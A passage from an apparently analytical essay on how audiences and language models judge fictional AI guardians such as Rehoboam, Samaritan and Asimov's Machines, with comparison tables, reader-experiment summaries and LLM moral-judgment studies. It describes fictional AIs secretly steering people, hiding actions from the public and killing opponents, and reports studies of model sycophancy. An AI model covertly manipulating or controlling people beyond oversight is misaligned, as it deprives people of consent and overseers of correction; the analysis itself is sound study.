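Her argument is weak. On Pettit's account, the weather can't dominate anybody because it isn't an agent, so people who escape it by acquiring a master haven't simply traded one master for a better one. She also admits her whole explanation is a guess. But Asimov has no one answer her, and a few lines later she says robots stand between mankind and destruction.

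Asimov Reviews finds the story dull but takes its ending at face value, as a "golden picture" of a world under Asimov's laws of robotics, with Byerley only "vaguely disturbed". Deseret News (2026) is warier. Its retelling begins by saying that the Machines don't make mistakes, adds "That's the idea, anyway", and then says that they are starting to glitch. The disturbing part of Calvin's account is that the Machines make these errors deliberately, not because they are glitching.

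The 2004 film *I, Robot* offers the most hostile reading of Asimov's Machines, giving their role to a computer called V.I.K.I. and making it the villain. V.I.K.I. reasons much as Calvin thinks the Machines do, but it sends robots to confine people to their homes and attack those who resist. The film gets a clear villain from Asimov's idea by changing what the guardian does as well as how the story presents it.

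### The cues side by side

The table sets six systems against eleven cues. The Daemon's column covers only the first novel.

| Kind | Cue | Rehoboam | ARIIA | The Daemon | Samaritan | The Machine | Asimov's Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Verdict the story invites | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned | Mostly approved | Mostly approved |
| Conduct | Disclosure | Known to exist, steering secret | Recruits know of threats, not the plan | Recruits and executives know, the public doesn't | Secret | Secret outside the team and a few officials | Known to exist, steering secret |
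| Conduct | Consent | Serac's only | None | Some recruits' | Its agents', not the public's | Most of the team's, not the public's | To the advice, not the steering |
| Conduct | Way out | None | None | Dangerous for many recruits | None for the public | Agents can refuse, the public can't | None, since it allows for disobedience |
| Conduct | Killing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through government agents | None shown |
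| Conduct | Altering minds | Yes | No | No | Yes, on a captured opponent | No | No |
| Conduct | Who benefits | The species, at outliers' expense | The nation, at recruits' expense | Its members | Humanity, on its own view | People in danger | Humanity, at opponents' expense |
| Conduct | Answerability | None | Rejects it | None | None in practice | Partly to Finch and the team | None |
| Conduct | Accuracy | High, with a serious miss | Right about the strike | Rarely fails | High | High, except after a reboot | Nearly perfect |
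| Telling | Viewpoint | A victim and rebels | Victims | Investigators and some recruits | Its opponents | Its own team | Officials and an expert |
| Telling | When the audience learns of the control | Early, from a victim's file | After the threats begin | After the first killings | As it comes online | At the start of every episode | In the last pages |
| Telling | Voice and look | A dark ring, and Serac | A cold voice on the phone | Recordings of a dead man | A threatening child | Phone calls, and Root | Brief written answers |

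Secrecy doesn't separate the guardians shown as tyrants from the ones their stories approve of, because all six systems hide at least part of what they do. Accuracy, public consent and whether the public has a way out don't separate them either. These factors may still matter to readers, but they can't explain why audiences are supposed to hate Samaritan and love the Machine. Answerability separates those two quite well, but it can't explain the approval of Asimov's Machines, which nobody on Earth can check or overrule.

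Whether a system kills is a better way to tell the condemned guardians from the approved ones. All four condemned systems kill people or have them killed, and Asimov's Machines don't. But the Machine in *Person of Interest* has supplied assassins with targets for years, and in *Freedom™* the Daemon is still killing people when Suarez invites readers to approve of what it has built.

Viewpoint best matches which systems the stories condemn and which they approve, and it fits *Freedom™* too. Audiences mostly see the condemned systems from the side of their victims or opponents, and the approved ones from the side of people who benefit from or trust them. This doesn't show that viewpoint produces the verdict, because a writer who has already decided that a machine is a tyrant will naturally follow someone it is hurting.

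A table this small will also produce some matches by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each system had each cue, a given cue would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching the verdicts perfectly, in either direction, and the chance that at least one of the eleven cues did so would be about 30 per cent. Real cues aren't independent, though. Whoever fills in the table also already knows the verdicts, which makes a close match easier to find.

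The choice of works is another problem. Nolan created three of the six systems, so the table may reflect his tastes as much as fiction in general. Stories that approve of the guardian are also hard to find. Nolan says benevolent AI hardly appears in the fiction he has read, and the Gizmodo writer could think of only one other example, the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, who are friendly but rather indifferent to humanity.

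### One case, changed one cue at a time

The man with the redirected job offers makes a better test. A neutral version of his story might read:

> Owen, a warehouse worker, applies for jobs through a system that most employers in his city use. It correctly predicts that he will kill himself within ten years if he keeps working nights. Without telling anyone, it hides his applications from employers offering night work and moves them up the list for day work. Its owner earns nothing extra. Owen takes a day job at a printing works. Ten years later he is alive and does not know what the system did.

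Each row below changes one thing.

| Change | New text | Is the conduct identical? |
|---|---|---|
| Told by the man | "I kept applying for night work and never heard back. Then a printing works took me on for days, and I've been there ten years." | Yes |
| Told by the system | "I predicted that Owen would kill himself if he kept working nights. I hid his applications from those employers and told nobody." | Yes |
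| Disclosed afterwards | After ten years, the system writes to Owen and explains what it did and why. | No. It is identical until the letter, which is a new act |
| Profitable to its owner | The printing works pays the system's owner a fee for hiring Owen. | The treatment of Owen is, but the owner now gains from it |
| Prediction wrong | The system predicts, wrongly, that he will kill himself. | Yes, if it had the same evidence, but the steering no longer saves him |

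Owen's account is the hardest to write because he doesn't know what happened. Someone who read only his version would learn about a difficult period and some good luck, but nothing about the system's conduct that they could judge. Letting him find out would change the events. One solution is to give every reader the same short log of what the system did, followed by either his account or the system's. The log also supports the system's version, since readers may doubt a prediction when the only evidence for it comes from the system that acted on it. The writer has to avoid adding "I was worried about Owen" to that version, because it would introduce a motive that the neutral version doesn't mention.

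To test only the order of disclosure, a writer would never let Owen learn of the steering and would hide it from the reader until the last line, much as Asimov does. If an experimenter used the letter instead and readers became more forgiving, the reason might be the system's honesty.

A system that acted partly for the fee would no longer be strictly paternalistic. The writer could add that the system would have done the same without a fee, though some readers won't believe that.

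Making the prediction wrong changes a single word. Owen is alive either way, so only the narrator can know that he would have been fine on nights. The writer also has to say why the system got it wrong. If it ignored his medical records, it behaved worse than the system in the neutral version, and readers would be right to judge it more harshly. If it had exactly the same evidence in both versions, readers who judged it more harshly would be blaming it for bad luck.

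## Experiments on human readers and viewers

One Dutch experiment used a story similar to that of Owen, the warehouse worker whose job applications were redirected. A man applies for a job, and readers hear about the interview either from him or from the manager who may turn him down. In *De rol van identificatie in narratieve overtuiging* (2007), De Graaf, Sanders and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people, most in their early twenties, to one of the two versions.

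The applicant uses a wheelchair after an accident and wants to work as a web designer, a job his injury doesn't affect. The company is in trouble after a fraud, and the manager worries about what clients will think. Each version is about 4,400 words long. It starts with scenes from the narrator's life, then moves to the same interview, and ends before readers learn whether the applicant gets the job.

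Readers answered on scales from 1 to 7. Those who read the applicant's version rated their empathy for him at 5.78 on average, against 4.75 among those who read the manager's version. They felt less empathy for the manager than the other group did (3.73 against 4.33) and agreed more strongly that employers should favour disabled candidates (3.99 against 3.49). The last difference is about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around the average.

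An effect of half a standard deviation would be respectable for a change of narrator, but the evidence for it is weak. The result was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction, but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on a two-sided test. With 30 readers per version, a two-sided test would detect a true difference of this size only about half the time.

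The two versions also give readers different facts. Readers of the applicant's version learn about his accident and physiotherapy, while readers of the manager's version learn about the fraud. Empathy for either man didn't explain the shift in readers' opinions, so De Graaf and colleagues suspected that these facts had caused it directly.

Viewpoint didn't decide whose side readers took, either. Even readers of the manager's version felt slightly more for the applicant on average. When they had to say whom they felt for most, half of them named the manager, while none of the readers of the applicant's version did. The researchers thought that people may side with the underdog, or may know more about looking for work than about hiring. Owen is an underdog too, so a system that narrates his story probably starts at a disadvantage.

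The same paper describes an older experiment by Andringa (1986) that came closer to measuring readers' verdicts. School pupils read about a trial narrated in the first person by either the accused or the judge. Those who read the accused's version showed more understanding for him.

### Viewpoint against self-interest

De Graaf and colleagues returned to the question with larger groups in *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion* (2012). In one experiment, 120 people read a story about two characters with opposing goals. In another, 200 people read a different story about two characters with opposing opinions. Each time, readers' attitudes moved towards the character whose perspective they had read.

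This time identification, meaning the connection a reader feels with a character, did help to explain the shift. Both papers report that viewpoint changes opinions, but they differ on how. The later experiments had more readers, which is a reason to trust them more. But the experimenters assigned only the viewpoint, and a reader may identify with a character because he already half agrees with him.

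Hoeken (2017), in *Narrative impact*, describes an experiment with a cleaner design. He and a colleague, Fikkers, wrote a story about a student who stops revising for an exam and argues with a friend about whether colleges should raise tuition fees. Both versions of the story contain the same arguments, but the main character supports the increase in one and opposes it in the other, with the friend taking the opposite side. According to *Issue-relevant thinking and identification as mechanisms of narrative persuasion*, 138 people took part.

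The readers were students who would have had to pay the increase, yet they viewed it more favourably when the main character supported it. About half had their own thoughts about the pros and cons, and those thoughts had some influence on their attitudes, but the main character's position had much more. They also identified with him more than with his friend when he argued against their interests.

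This matters for stories in which somebody defends the machine. In *Westworld*, Liam Dempsey Jr. has a decent argument for keeping the forecasts secret, but viewers hear it while they are following Caleb. Byerley raises a decent objection in "The Evitable Conflict", but Calvin gets the last word. If the tuition result carries over, readers will lean towards whichever speaker the story follows, even when both sides have equally good lines.

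Every reader has more in common with Owen than with the system that steers him, so it would help to know whether a story's viewpoint can outweigh a reader's similarity to a character. *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion* reports two studies of 120 people each. In one, a lawyer had a conflict with another character, and half of the readers were law students. In the other, the main character was a general practitioner, and half of the readers were medical students. Both the viewpoint and the reader's field of study affected identification. Hoeken, one of the researchers, concludes that viewpoint can make readers identify with a character even when another character is more like them.

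However, a lawyer's opponent is still a person, with a body and something to lose. A machine narrator may be too unlike the reader for the same technique to work. These experiments also measured opinions on issues such as hiring or tuition, not whether readers thought a character had acted wrongly. Someone could finish the manager's story less supportive of preferential hiring and still think he treated the applicant badly.

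### Heroes and villains at first sight

Researchers who study how audiences judge characters mostly start from affective disposition theory. In its basic form, the theory is that viewers approve or disapprove of what a character does and come to like or dislike the character as a result. They then enjoy seeing the characters they like do well and the ones they dislike get punished. Baldwin explains in a thesis that, according to the theory, audiences constantly monitor whether characters behave morally.

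In 2004 the media researcher Arthur Raney argued that people who have seen a lot of stories learn what heroes and villains look like, so they can form an opinion of a character who hasn't done anything yet. Rehoboam's dark ring and ARIIA's cold voice could prompt such early opinions.

Grizzard and colleagues built an experiment in 2018 to separate the shortcut from the longer route. *Character Gender and Disposition Formation in Narratives* describes the method and repeats it with both male and female characters:

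1. Participants see a picture of a character. The villainous version has black clothes, black hair, a stern face and a scar. The heroic one has lighter clothes and hair, a relaxed face and no scar.
2. They rate how moral the character seems, for example whether he or she would treat people equally.
3. They read a short story in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workers. The character either pulls a lever, which saves the five but kills one person on a side track, or does nothing.
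4. They rate the character's behaviour, and then rate the character's morality again.

Of 392 students recruited at an American university, 270 finished the survey and passed all the attention checks. Before the story, they rated the heroic-looking characters 4.48 out of 7 for morality and the villainous-looking ones 3.20, a big difference to result from clothes, hair and a scar. But looks had no significant effect on how they judged the behaviour. They approved more of pulling the lever (4.99) than of doing nothing (3.85), whoever did it.

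So a sinister appearance may change what people expect of a character without changing what they think of a particular act. It can still affect their final verdict on the character, though less than behaviour does. The researchers estimated how strongly each step in the process led to the next, and multiplying their estimates along each route gives a rough comparison of the two effects. For female characters, the effect is about 0.20 for looks and 0.37 for behaviour. For male characters, it is about 0.08 for looks and 0.22 for behaviour, but the effect of looks may be zero because early impressions of the men didn't reliably predict later ones.

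These numbers could be too high or too low for guardians. Letting five people die by doing nothing is very different from locking up outliers, so behaviour probably matters more with Rehoboam than it did here. But appearance could also matter more, because the students saw one picture and read one short story, while *Westworld* viewers saw the ring repeatedly over eight episodes. The trolley story also makes clear what happened, whereas viewers who can't tell whether Rehoboam wants Caleb dead can rely more on its appearance to judge it.

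Because courts tend to punish women less severely than men, the researchers expected behaviour to affect judgments of female characters less than judgments of male ones, but it affected them more. ARIIA speaks with a woman's voice, so audiences might judge its crimes a little more harshly than they would with a male voice, though one experiment with pictures of humans is weak evidence for this.

### Do audiences excuse characters they like?

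The trolley experiments give little support to the idea, often drawn from affective disposition theory, that audiences forgive their favourites. In the 2018 study, participants' first impressions of a character were related to how much they approved of the character's behaviour. Two later studies with the same story, including the one on gender, found no such relationship, so either the effect is weak or the first result was a fluke.

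Other findings suggest that liking a character can make audiences stricter. *How Moral Expectancy Violations Influence Audiences’ Affective Dispositions Toward Characters* reports four studies, some of which used a purpose-built visual novel, an illustrated story read on screen. Behaviour that clashed with a character's role changed people's feelings about protagonists more than about antagonists. People were especially strict with characters they saw as moral paragons.

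Villains may benefit from low expectations. ZME Science quotes Grizzard as saying that perceived villains get "a bigger boost" from good actions than heroes do, and he gives Severus Snape from the Harry Potter books as an example. The two findings fit together if people react mostly to behavior they don't expect, such as kindness from a villain or cruelty from a hero.

On this account, Samaritan's day without crime in *Person of Interest* should have earned it a lot of credit, but the A.V. Club's reviewer saw it as manipulation. One critic can't refute an experiment, but surprise might stop helping when viewers can explain away a villain's good deed by suspecting a hidden motive, and a secretive machine could nearly always have one. Conversely, when the Machine asks its team to kill a congressman, viewers who have come to trust it may be more shocked than they would be by the same request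 from Samaritan.

Audiences seem to accept competent villains. University at Buffalo's *You need more than just a white hat to tell the hero* (2017) mentions earlier research in which heroes and villains differed in morality but not in competence, and quotes Grizzard as saying that villains are "good at being bad". Accuracy also doesn't distinguish the condemned guardians from the approved ones.

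### Whose purpose the steering serves

The best evidence on benevolent steering comes from American politics. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) asked whether people judge a nudge by how it works or by whose goals it serves.

In their first experiment, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges, such as enrolling people in a programme automatically or telling them what most others do. The researchers paired each nudge at random with an example of its use, which might be helping poor people claim food stamps, helping rich people claim a tax break, or promoting lessons on safe sex or on intelligent design. One nudge in five had no example. The researchers told participants to ignore the example and rate the technique in general, including how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was.

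Participants didn't set aside their politics when rating nudges. The researchers estimated that a very liberal participant would rate a nudge 0.62 standard deviations higher with a liberal example than with a conservative one, while a very conservative participant would favor the conservative example by 0.26. Moderates showed less bias.

The second experiment is nearer to a true matched pair. In it, 355 people read about a law that encouraged companies to enrol their staff in pension plans automatically, while letting anyone opt out. Some read that the Bush administration had enforced it and others that the Obama administration had, and both statements were true. The law, its method and its purpose stayed the same, and only the fact mentioned changed, so this is a telling cue in the strict sense. The estimated bias was 0.51 standard deviations for very liberal participants and 0.60 for very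 conservative ones.

That result is fragile, though. It barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only when the researchers excluded 73 people who already knew about the law.

Experienced officials did no better than the public. Among 107 senior leaders in government, the estimated bias at the two ends of the political scale was 0.73 and 0.85. Among 48 mayors it was 0.86 and 1.00, but the sample was too small for the result to reach statistical significance. When the researchers named no sponsor and gave no partisan example, participants' politics made no difference in either of the first two experiments.

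When people call something manipulative, they may partly mean that they dislike its purpose. Kevin Carson's delight in the Daemon, including its murder of spammers, is an extreme case, because the network in *Freedom™* builds the kind of economy he favours. A reader who thinks small farms are a romantic waste of land would probably describe the same program very differently.

Principles may matter more than these results suggest. Tannenbaum and colleagues measured one, a general dislike of government interference. When the nudges came with political examples, people's attitudes to the goal predicted their ratings about three times as strongly as this dislike did. But the nudges were mild, openly described, and left people free to choose. A principled opponent of interference has much more to object to when a system hides a man's job applications and gives him no way to stop it.

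### Unnoticed and concealed

The "covert" nudges in several surveys are milder than covert steering. Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, tested whether people prefer "overt" programmes, which work through conscious reasoning, to "covert" ones, which work on subconscious processes. *Do Europeans like nudges?* gives the sample as 2,775 people in Canada and the United States. Respondents generally viewed both kinds favourably but supported the overt kind more strongly.

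Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, found much the same in two representative samples of Americans. Participants viewed defaults and the ordering of options less favourably than nudges that educate people. They still supported most of the nudges, but both samples opposed making everyone an organ donor unless they opt out. That policy uses the same mechanism as automatic pension enrolment. The purpose of a default seems to matter at least as much as its mechanism, as Tannenbaum and colleagues also found.

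An influence can go unnoticed without anyone hiding it. A cafeteria that puts the fruit first can explain why on a sign, so it easily meets the publicity condition. The order may still influence diners who don't stop to think, so it would count as covert in these surveys. In Owen's case, by contrast, the system leaves his thinking untouched, but he can't see what it does to his applications.

The surveys therefore offer only indirect evidence about secrecy. If people approve slightly less of influence they might not notice, they would presumably approve even less of influence that someone is hiding from them. A direct test would describe the same default twice, changing only whether the organisation tells people about it.

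### When the decision-maker is a machine

People may object to an AI guardian because it is a machine, before they consider anything it does. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies. In the first six, people disliked the idea of machines making morally relevant decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. Their dislike was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. In two of those six studies, the dislike persisted even when the decisions turned out well.

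If that is right, a guardian can't earn approval through results alone. Serac's statistics on crime and hunger wouldn't win over people who think a machine shouldn't have been deciding at all. A writer could do more by giving the machine an inner life. *Person of Interest* does this when Root discovers the nightly erasures, whereas ARIIA shows little sign of feeling anything. Only an experiment that varied the machine's apparent feelings could show that they affect approval, because people who dislike machine decisions for other reasons may also be quick to say that machines can't feel.

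*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* reports four studies by Myers and Everett, with 2,604 participants in total. Participants expected an AI that gives moral advice to be more utilitarian, which roughly means recommending whatever does the most good overall, even at some people's expense. They also distrusted advisers who reason this way.

This seems to clash with the trolley experiments, in which students clearly approved of killing one person to save five, but people can approve of an act and still be wary of whoever is willing to do it. The person who pulls the lever faces a single emergency, while an adviser with a general rule of sacrificing the few for the many might one day apply it to you. Viewers could react to ARIIA in the same way, accepting that a few deaths can be worth it to prevent many more but still not wanting to live in a country where a computer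 makes that decision.

People can dislike the idea of machines making decisions without judging a machine's act more harshly than a person's. Someone could think that no computer should decide who gets parole and still find a computer's parole decision as fair as the same decision from a judge. For a hidden guardian, the useful comparison is between a machine and a person who secretly do the same thing for the same reason.

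### Testing Owen's story

None of the experiments described here used a story about a hidden guardian. Only those on viewpoint, appearance and behaviour used stories to test the cues, and the characters in those stories were human. The experiments on purpose and unnoticed influence used descriptions of public policy, and those on machines used questions about who should make or advise on moral decisions. The table shows how much each experiment differs from a guardian story.

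| Cue | Nearest evidence | What is different about a hidden guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | The job interview and the tuition argument | The narrator may be a machine, and readers judge conduct rather than an issue |
| Voice and look | Heroic and villainous pictures | It often has no face, and audiences meet it many times |
| Killing | The trolley story | Its victims are often people who have got in its way |
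| Who benefits | Food stamps and tax breaks | People can't opt out of the steering |
| Disclosure | Surveys on overt and covert nudges | Someone is actively concealing what happens |
| Machine or human | Studies of moral decisions and advice | It has already acted, and nobody gave it permission |

An experiment on Owen's story could combine two of these cues. It would keep the shared log and the two possible narrators, Owen or whoever steered him. It would also vary whether an AI system or a human careers officer secretly steered him, with exactly the same actions in each case. Each reader should see only one of the four versions, because Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that comparing examples side by side helps people discount what is biasing them.

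The trolley studies suggest asking readers about the act and the actor separately, since a cue can affect one judgment and not the other. It would also be sensible to ask how manipulative they found the steering and, at the end, how much they care about preventing suicide. Without that last question, a reader who already shared the system's goal could be mistaken for one persuaded by its narration.

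The number of readers needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions, an experimenter needs about 64 readers for each. A difference half as large would take about 250 each. The experimenter could also test whether viewpoint matters less when the narrator is a machine. If viewpoint shifted verdicts by half a standard deviation for the careers officer and not at all for the AI, this test would need about 500 readers across all four versions. That is feasible online, and only a little more than Tannenbaum and colleagues had in their first experiment.

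The study should also ask readers whether the story reminds them of anything. The 73 people who already knew about the pension law showed no reliable sign of caring which president had enforced it. Readers who recognise Rehoboam in the careers system may likewise make up their minds before they finish the story.

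## Tests of how language models judge retold events

Language models could also judge Owen's story, but the most useful study so far tests them on quarrels between ordinary people. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models judged each post in its original form and in eleven retellings.

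### Quarrels retold eleven ways

The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the retellings, which fall into three families:

- Surface edits remove a sentence, change a trivial detail such as the time of day, or add an irrelevant remark about something like the weather.
- Viewpoint changes either retell the post in the third person, about "the main person", or keep the first person but drop the forum's slang.
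- Persuasion edits add a sentence for or against the narrator, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

Two people checked 100 retellings and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, though one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

Models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different verdicts on the same text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore ran every original post three times and took the majority verdict as the baseline. The noise floor is the share of posts on which the three runs disagreed. We learn something from a retelling only if it changes verdicts more often than rerunning the original post does. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed, from 129,156 judgments of retold posts.

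| Model | Noise floor | Surface | Viewpoint | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 |

On average, surface edits look like noise, but they changed GPT-4.1's verdicts at almost twice the rate of its noise floor. That floor is also set high, because it counts a post if any of three runs differs, while each retelling got only one run. Viewpoint changes clearly exceed the noise floor for every model. The choice of model mattered slightly more than viewpoint, since any two of the four disagreed on about 29 per cent of posts.

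### What the viewpoint change really changed

The forum's posts are already in the first person, so the first-person retelling kept the same point of view. It reworded "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" as "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" and still changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 per cent for the third-person retelling. Moving from "I" to "the main person" may therefore account for only about six percentage points of the effect.

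The rest could come from the missing slang or from the answer labels, which the researchers changed at the same time. A model that recognises the forum may lean towards the verdicts its members usually give. Consistent with this, after both viewpoint changes the models less often blamed only one party and more often blamed everyone or no one.

Of the 5,640 verdicts that changed after a shift in viewpoint, 45 per cent still blamed the narrator or still cleared him, for example by moving from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault". Another 1,852 went from clearing him to blaming him, and 1,254 went the other way. Roughly 13 per cent of retellings therefore reversed the judgment of him, but most of these reversals cancelled out, so the overall rate of blame rose by less than 3 percentage points. Retelling made verdicts much less predictable without shifting them strongly in one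 direction, whereas a film-maker who gives a machine a cold voice wants to shift every viewer's judgment the same way.

Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone changed most often, and verdicts against the other party changed least. The exact rates are doubtful, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the figure for no-blame verdicts as 30.2 per cent in one passage and 54.0 per cent in another. Posts on which a model gave different verdicts in identical runs were also the ones on which a retelling was likely to change its verdict.

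### Self-defence that backfires

Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" moved verdicts 4.3 percentage points towards blaming the narrator. That could be reasonable, since his friends' opinions are some evidence. Having him insist that he did nothing wrong increased the share of verdicts against him by 1.9 points, though it should have helped him if the models simply flatter people.

In one post, a man's girlfriend asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. Caffeine has often given her severe anxiety, so he asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it. She is upset and feels judged. Three of the four models blamed no one at first, but three blamed him after the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Claude called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek said he should have respected her autonomy.

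The researchers chose this post because it shows the effect vividly, and the average effect is much smaller. A man who asks whether he was wrong is also arguably behaving better than one who is sure he wasn't. Still, the models had the same information about the tea both times, and most objected to his paternalism only when he sounded sure of himself.

### The form of the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how they asked the question mattered more than how they told the story. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unaltered posts. Moving the instructions into the system message, where developers put a chat model's standing instructions, changed 22.5 per cent. Giving the model the post without instructions changed 55 per cent.

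The first two figures are no higher than the one for viewpoint. They also come from 100 posts that the researchers picked to include equal numbers of each verdict, so the sample has more fragile cases than the full set, where over half of the verdicts blamed the other party. Only the bare post clearly had a bigger effect than retelling, and part of that effect may be error, because another model sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts and agreed with human raters only about half the time. It did much better on the simpler question of whether the narrator was at fault.

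Some of the change is surely real. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases when given fixed answers, but in only 9.2 per cent without them, when they mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. A model that calls a guardian a tyrant when asked to pick from a list might never use the word if it were only shown the story.

Extended reasoning doesn't make a model's verdicts much more consistent. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three fixed-answer formats for 67.8 per cent of texts without it and 69.2 per cent with it. Developers have since replaced all four of the study's models, and newer ones may be more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares quick and reasoned answers from five newer families. Claude and Gemini each changed 1 per cent of their verdicts, GPT-5.5 changed 6 per cent, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 8 per cent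 and Qwen3.5 changed 9 per cent. That study allowed only two verdicts and took the majority of three answers, which hides much of the noise, and its figures don't measure the effect of viewpoint.

### Hearing the other side

Neither of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's viewpoint changes has the other party tell the story, though that change would matter most for Caleb and Rehoboam. Other researchers have made that change while studying sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with or flatter their users. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *ELEPHANT* that models cleared, on average, 42 per cent of the narrators whom the forum had blamed.

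Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave newer models 1,000 conflicts, each told once by each side. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3 per cent of the conflicts through the programming interface for developers, but in only 43 per cent through the public chat website. A finding about a model accessed one way may therefore not hold for the version most people talk to.

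The models could only answer "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole", so a model that thought neither person had done wrong had to clear both. Clearing both sides therefore doesn't prove that the verdict depends on who tells the story. In one pair of accounts, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes "a much-needed night with my coworkers". Siding with both seems fair. The mother also gives a reason that the child leaves out, so the two accounts differ slightly in their facts as well as their viewpoint.

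Training also rewards a chat model for pleasing the user, who is the narrator here, and this creates an incentive to be tactful. That incentive would be missing if a user asked about Rehoboam, because the user would not be the one being judged.

### Reasons to break a rule

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed the content of the story more openly in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They used 302 dilemmas in which a model must either keep a moral rule or break it for some benefit. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. One spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, another describes the victims' suffering (the hostages' screams on a recording), and the third turns strangers into the model's own family or friends.

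Only the screams come close to changing how the story is told without changing the facts, because the hostages were presumably terrified already. Making the hostages relatives changes the facts. Spelling out the benefits of killing the leader changes both the telling and the facts to some extent, since anyone could guess that it would save the hostages but not that it might also prevent further crimes.

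Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They collected 60 answers to each version, using three wordings of the question and both orders of the options, so the results are less likely to depend on one wording or order. In the plain dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. The additions typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it, and strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones.

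Two of the rules apply directly to hidden guardians. Spelling out the benefits made models 9.6 points more willing to deprive someone of freedom and 5.8 points more willing to deceive. Describing the suffering had almost the same effects, at 9.0 and 5.3 points. Each figure comes from 14 to 26 dilemmas, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. The participants' answers shifted most, by 12.2 points, when the victims were made family or friends, followed by 10.5 points for suffering and 8.3 for benefits. Most models responded most to benefits. This contrast is plausible but tentative, because the ranges of uncertainty around the three human figures overlap heavily and the participants, mostly young Europeans, were told to go with their first intuition. Models that matched people's answers to the plain dilemmas often responded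 differently when the details changed.

This sensitivity can also be adjusted without training. Sauter and Schirmer measured how the internal activity of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, differed between a plain dilemma and its altered version, and averaged the difference over many pairs. Adding this average to the model's activity while it answered made it respond more strongly to context, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 points.

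A story can also affect how a model judges something unrelated. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) placed long, bleak stories about bullying, betrayal and corruption before standard moral test questions. Accuracy fell by 12 to 31 per cent on average, and first-person stories lowered it more than third-person ones. The bleakness is responsible only if equally long neutral text wouldn't cause the same drop. In that case, a model that has just read a whole season of *Westworld* might judge Rehoboam differently from one that has read a single scene.

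### Inferences about Rehoboam

None of these studies asked a model to judge a powerful machine that secretly steers people. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) is the closest in subject. It includes a statement that political oppression is right for a short period if nothing else can ensure people's well-being, but the statement describes no particular events that could be retold. The conclusions below about Rehoboam are inferred from how models judged quarrels and short dilemmas.

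If an experimenter disguised the scenes and retold them to a model, its verdict on Dempsey's murder or the facility in Mexico would probably stay the same however they were retold, because the models kept their firmest verdicts about the forum posts. The years in which Caleb gets only menial work are closer to the borderline cases. A neutral third-person account of them would probably make the verdict vary more from run to run, but it is hard to say in which direction.

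Adding Serac's forecast of extinction would probably soften the verdict. If a model approved of withholding the work in 30 of 100 answers (an invented figure), a shift like the one for depriving people of freedom would raise that to about 40, and the model would still usually condemn the system. The comparison is loose because Sauter and Schirmer asked what the model itself would do, not whether the system acted rightly. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates these two kinds of question, asking both "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?" Neither answer guarantees good conduct. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that do well on tests of moral judgment can still act destructively as agents with conflicting goals.

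A Rehoboam that admitted doubts might be judged more favorably than one that used the same facts to defend itself. This is the weakest of the inferences, because defensiveness in a quarrel suggests something about a person's character but may not mean the same thing in a machine.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 partly to avoid any in the models' training data. That isn't possible with *Westworld*, so a retelling would have to be disguised well enough that models don't recognize it. The experimenter should also keep the answer labels the same in every version, and ask separately whether the system did wrong and whether someone should switch it off. In the medical cases of *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models assessed patients' responsibility much as people did but refused to act on that assessment. A model could likewise condemn what Rehoboam did to Caleb but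 decline to say that Caleb should erase the system.

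## Experiments that train language models on stories

Training a language model on a story changes the model's parameters, so the story could affect conversations that have nothing to do with fiction, whereas a story in a prompt affects only the answers that follow it. The training experiments most relevant to hidden guardians used other stories and documents, but together they vary most of what matters in a guardian story: what the AI does, whom it resembles, how the narrator presents it and what reasons the text gives.

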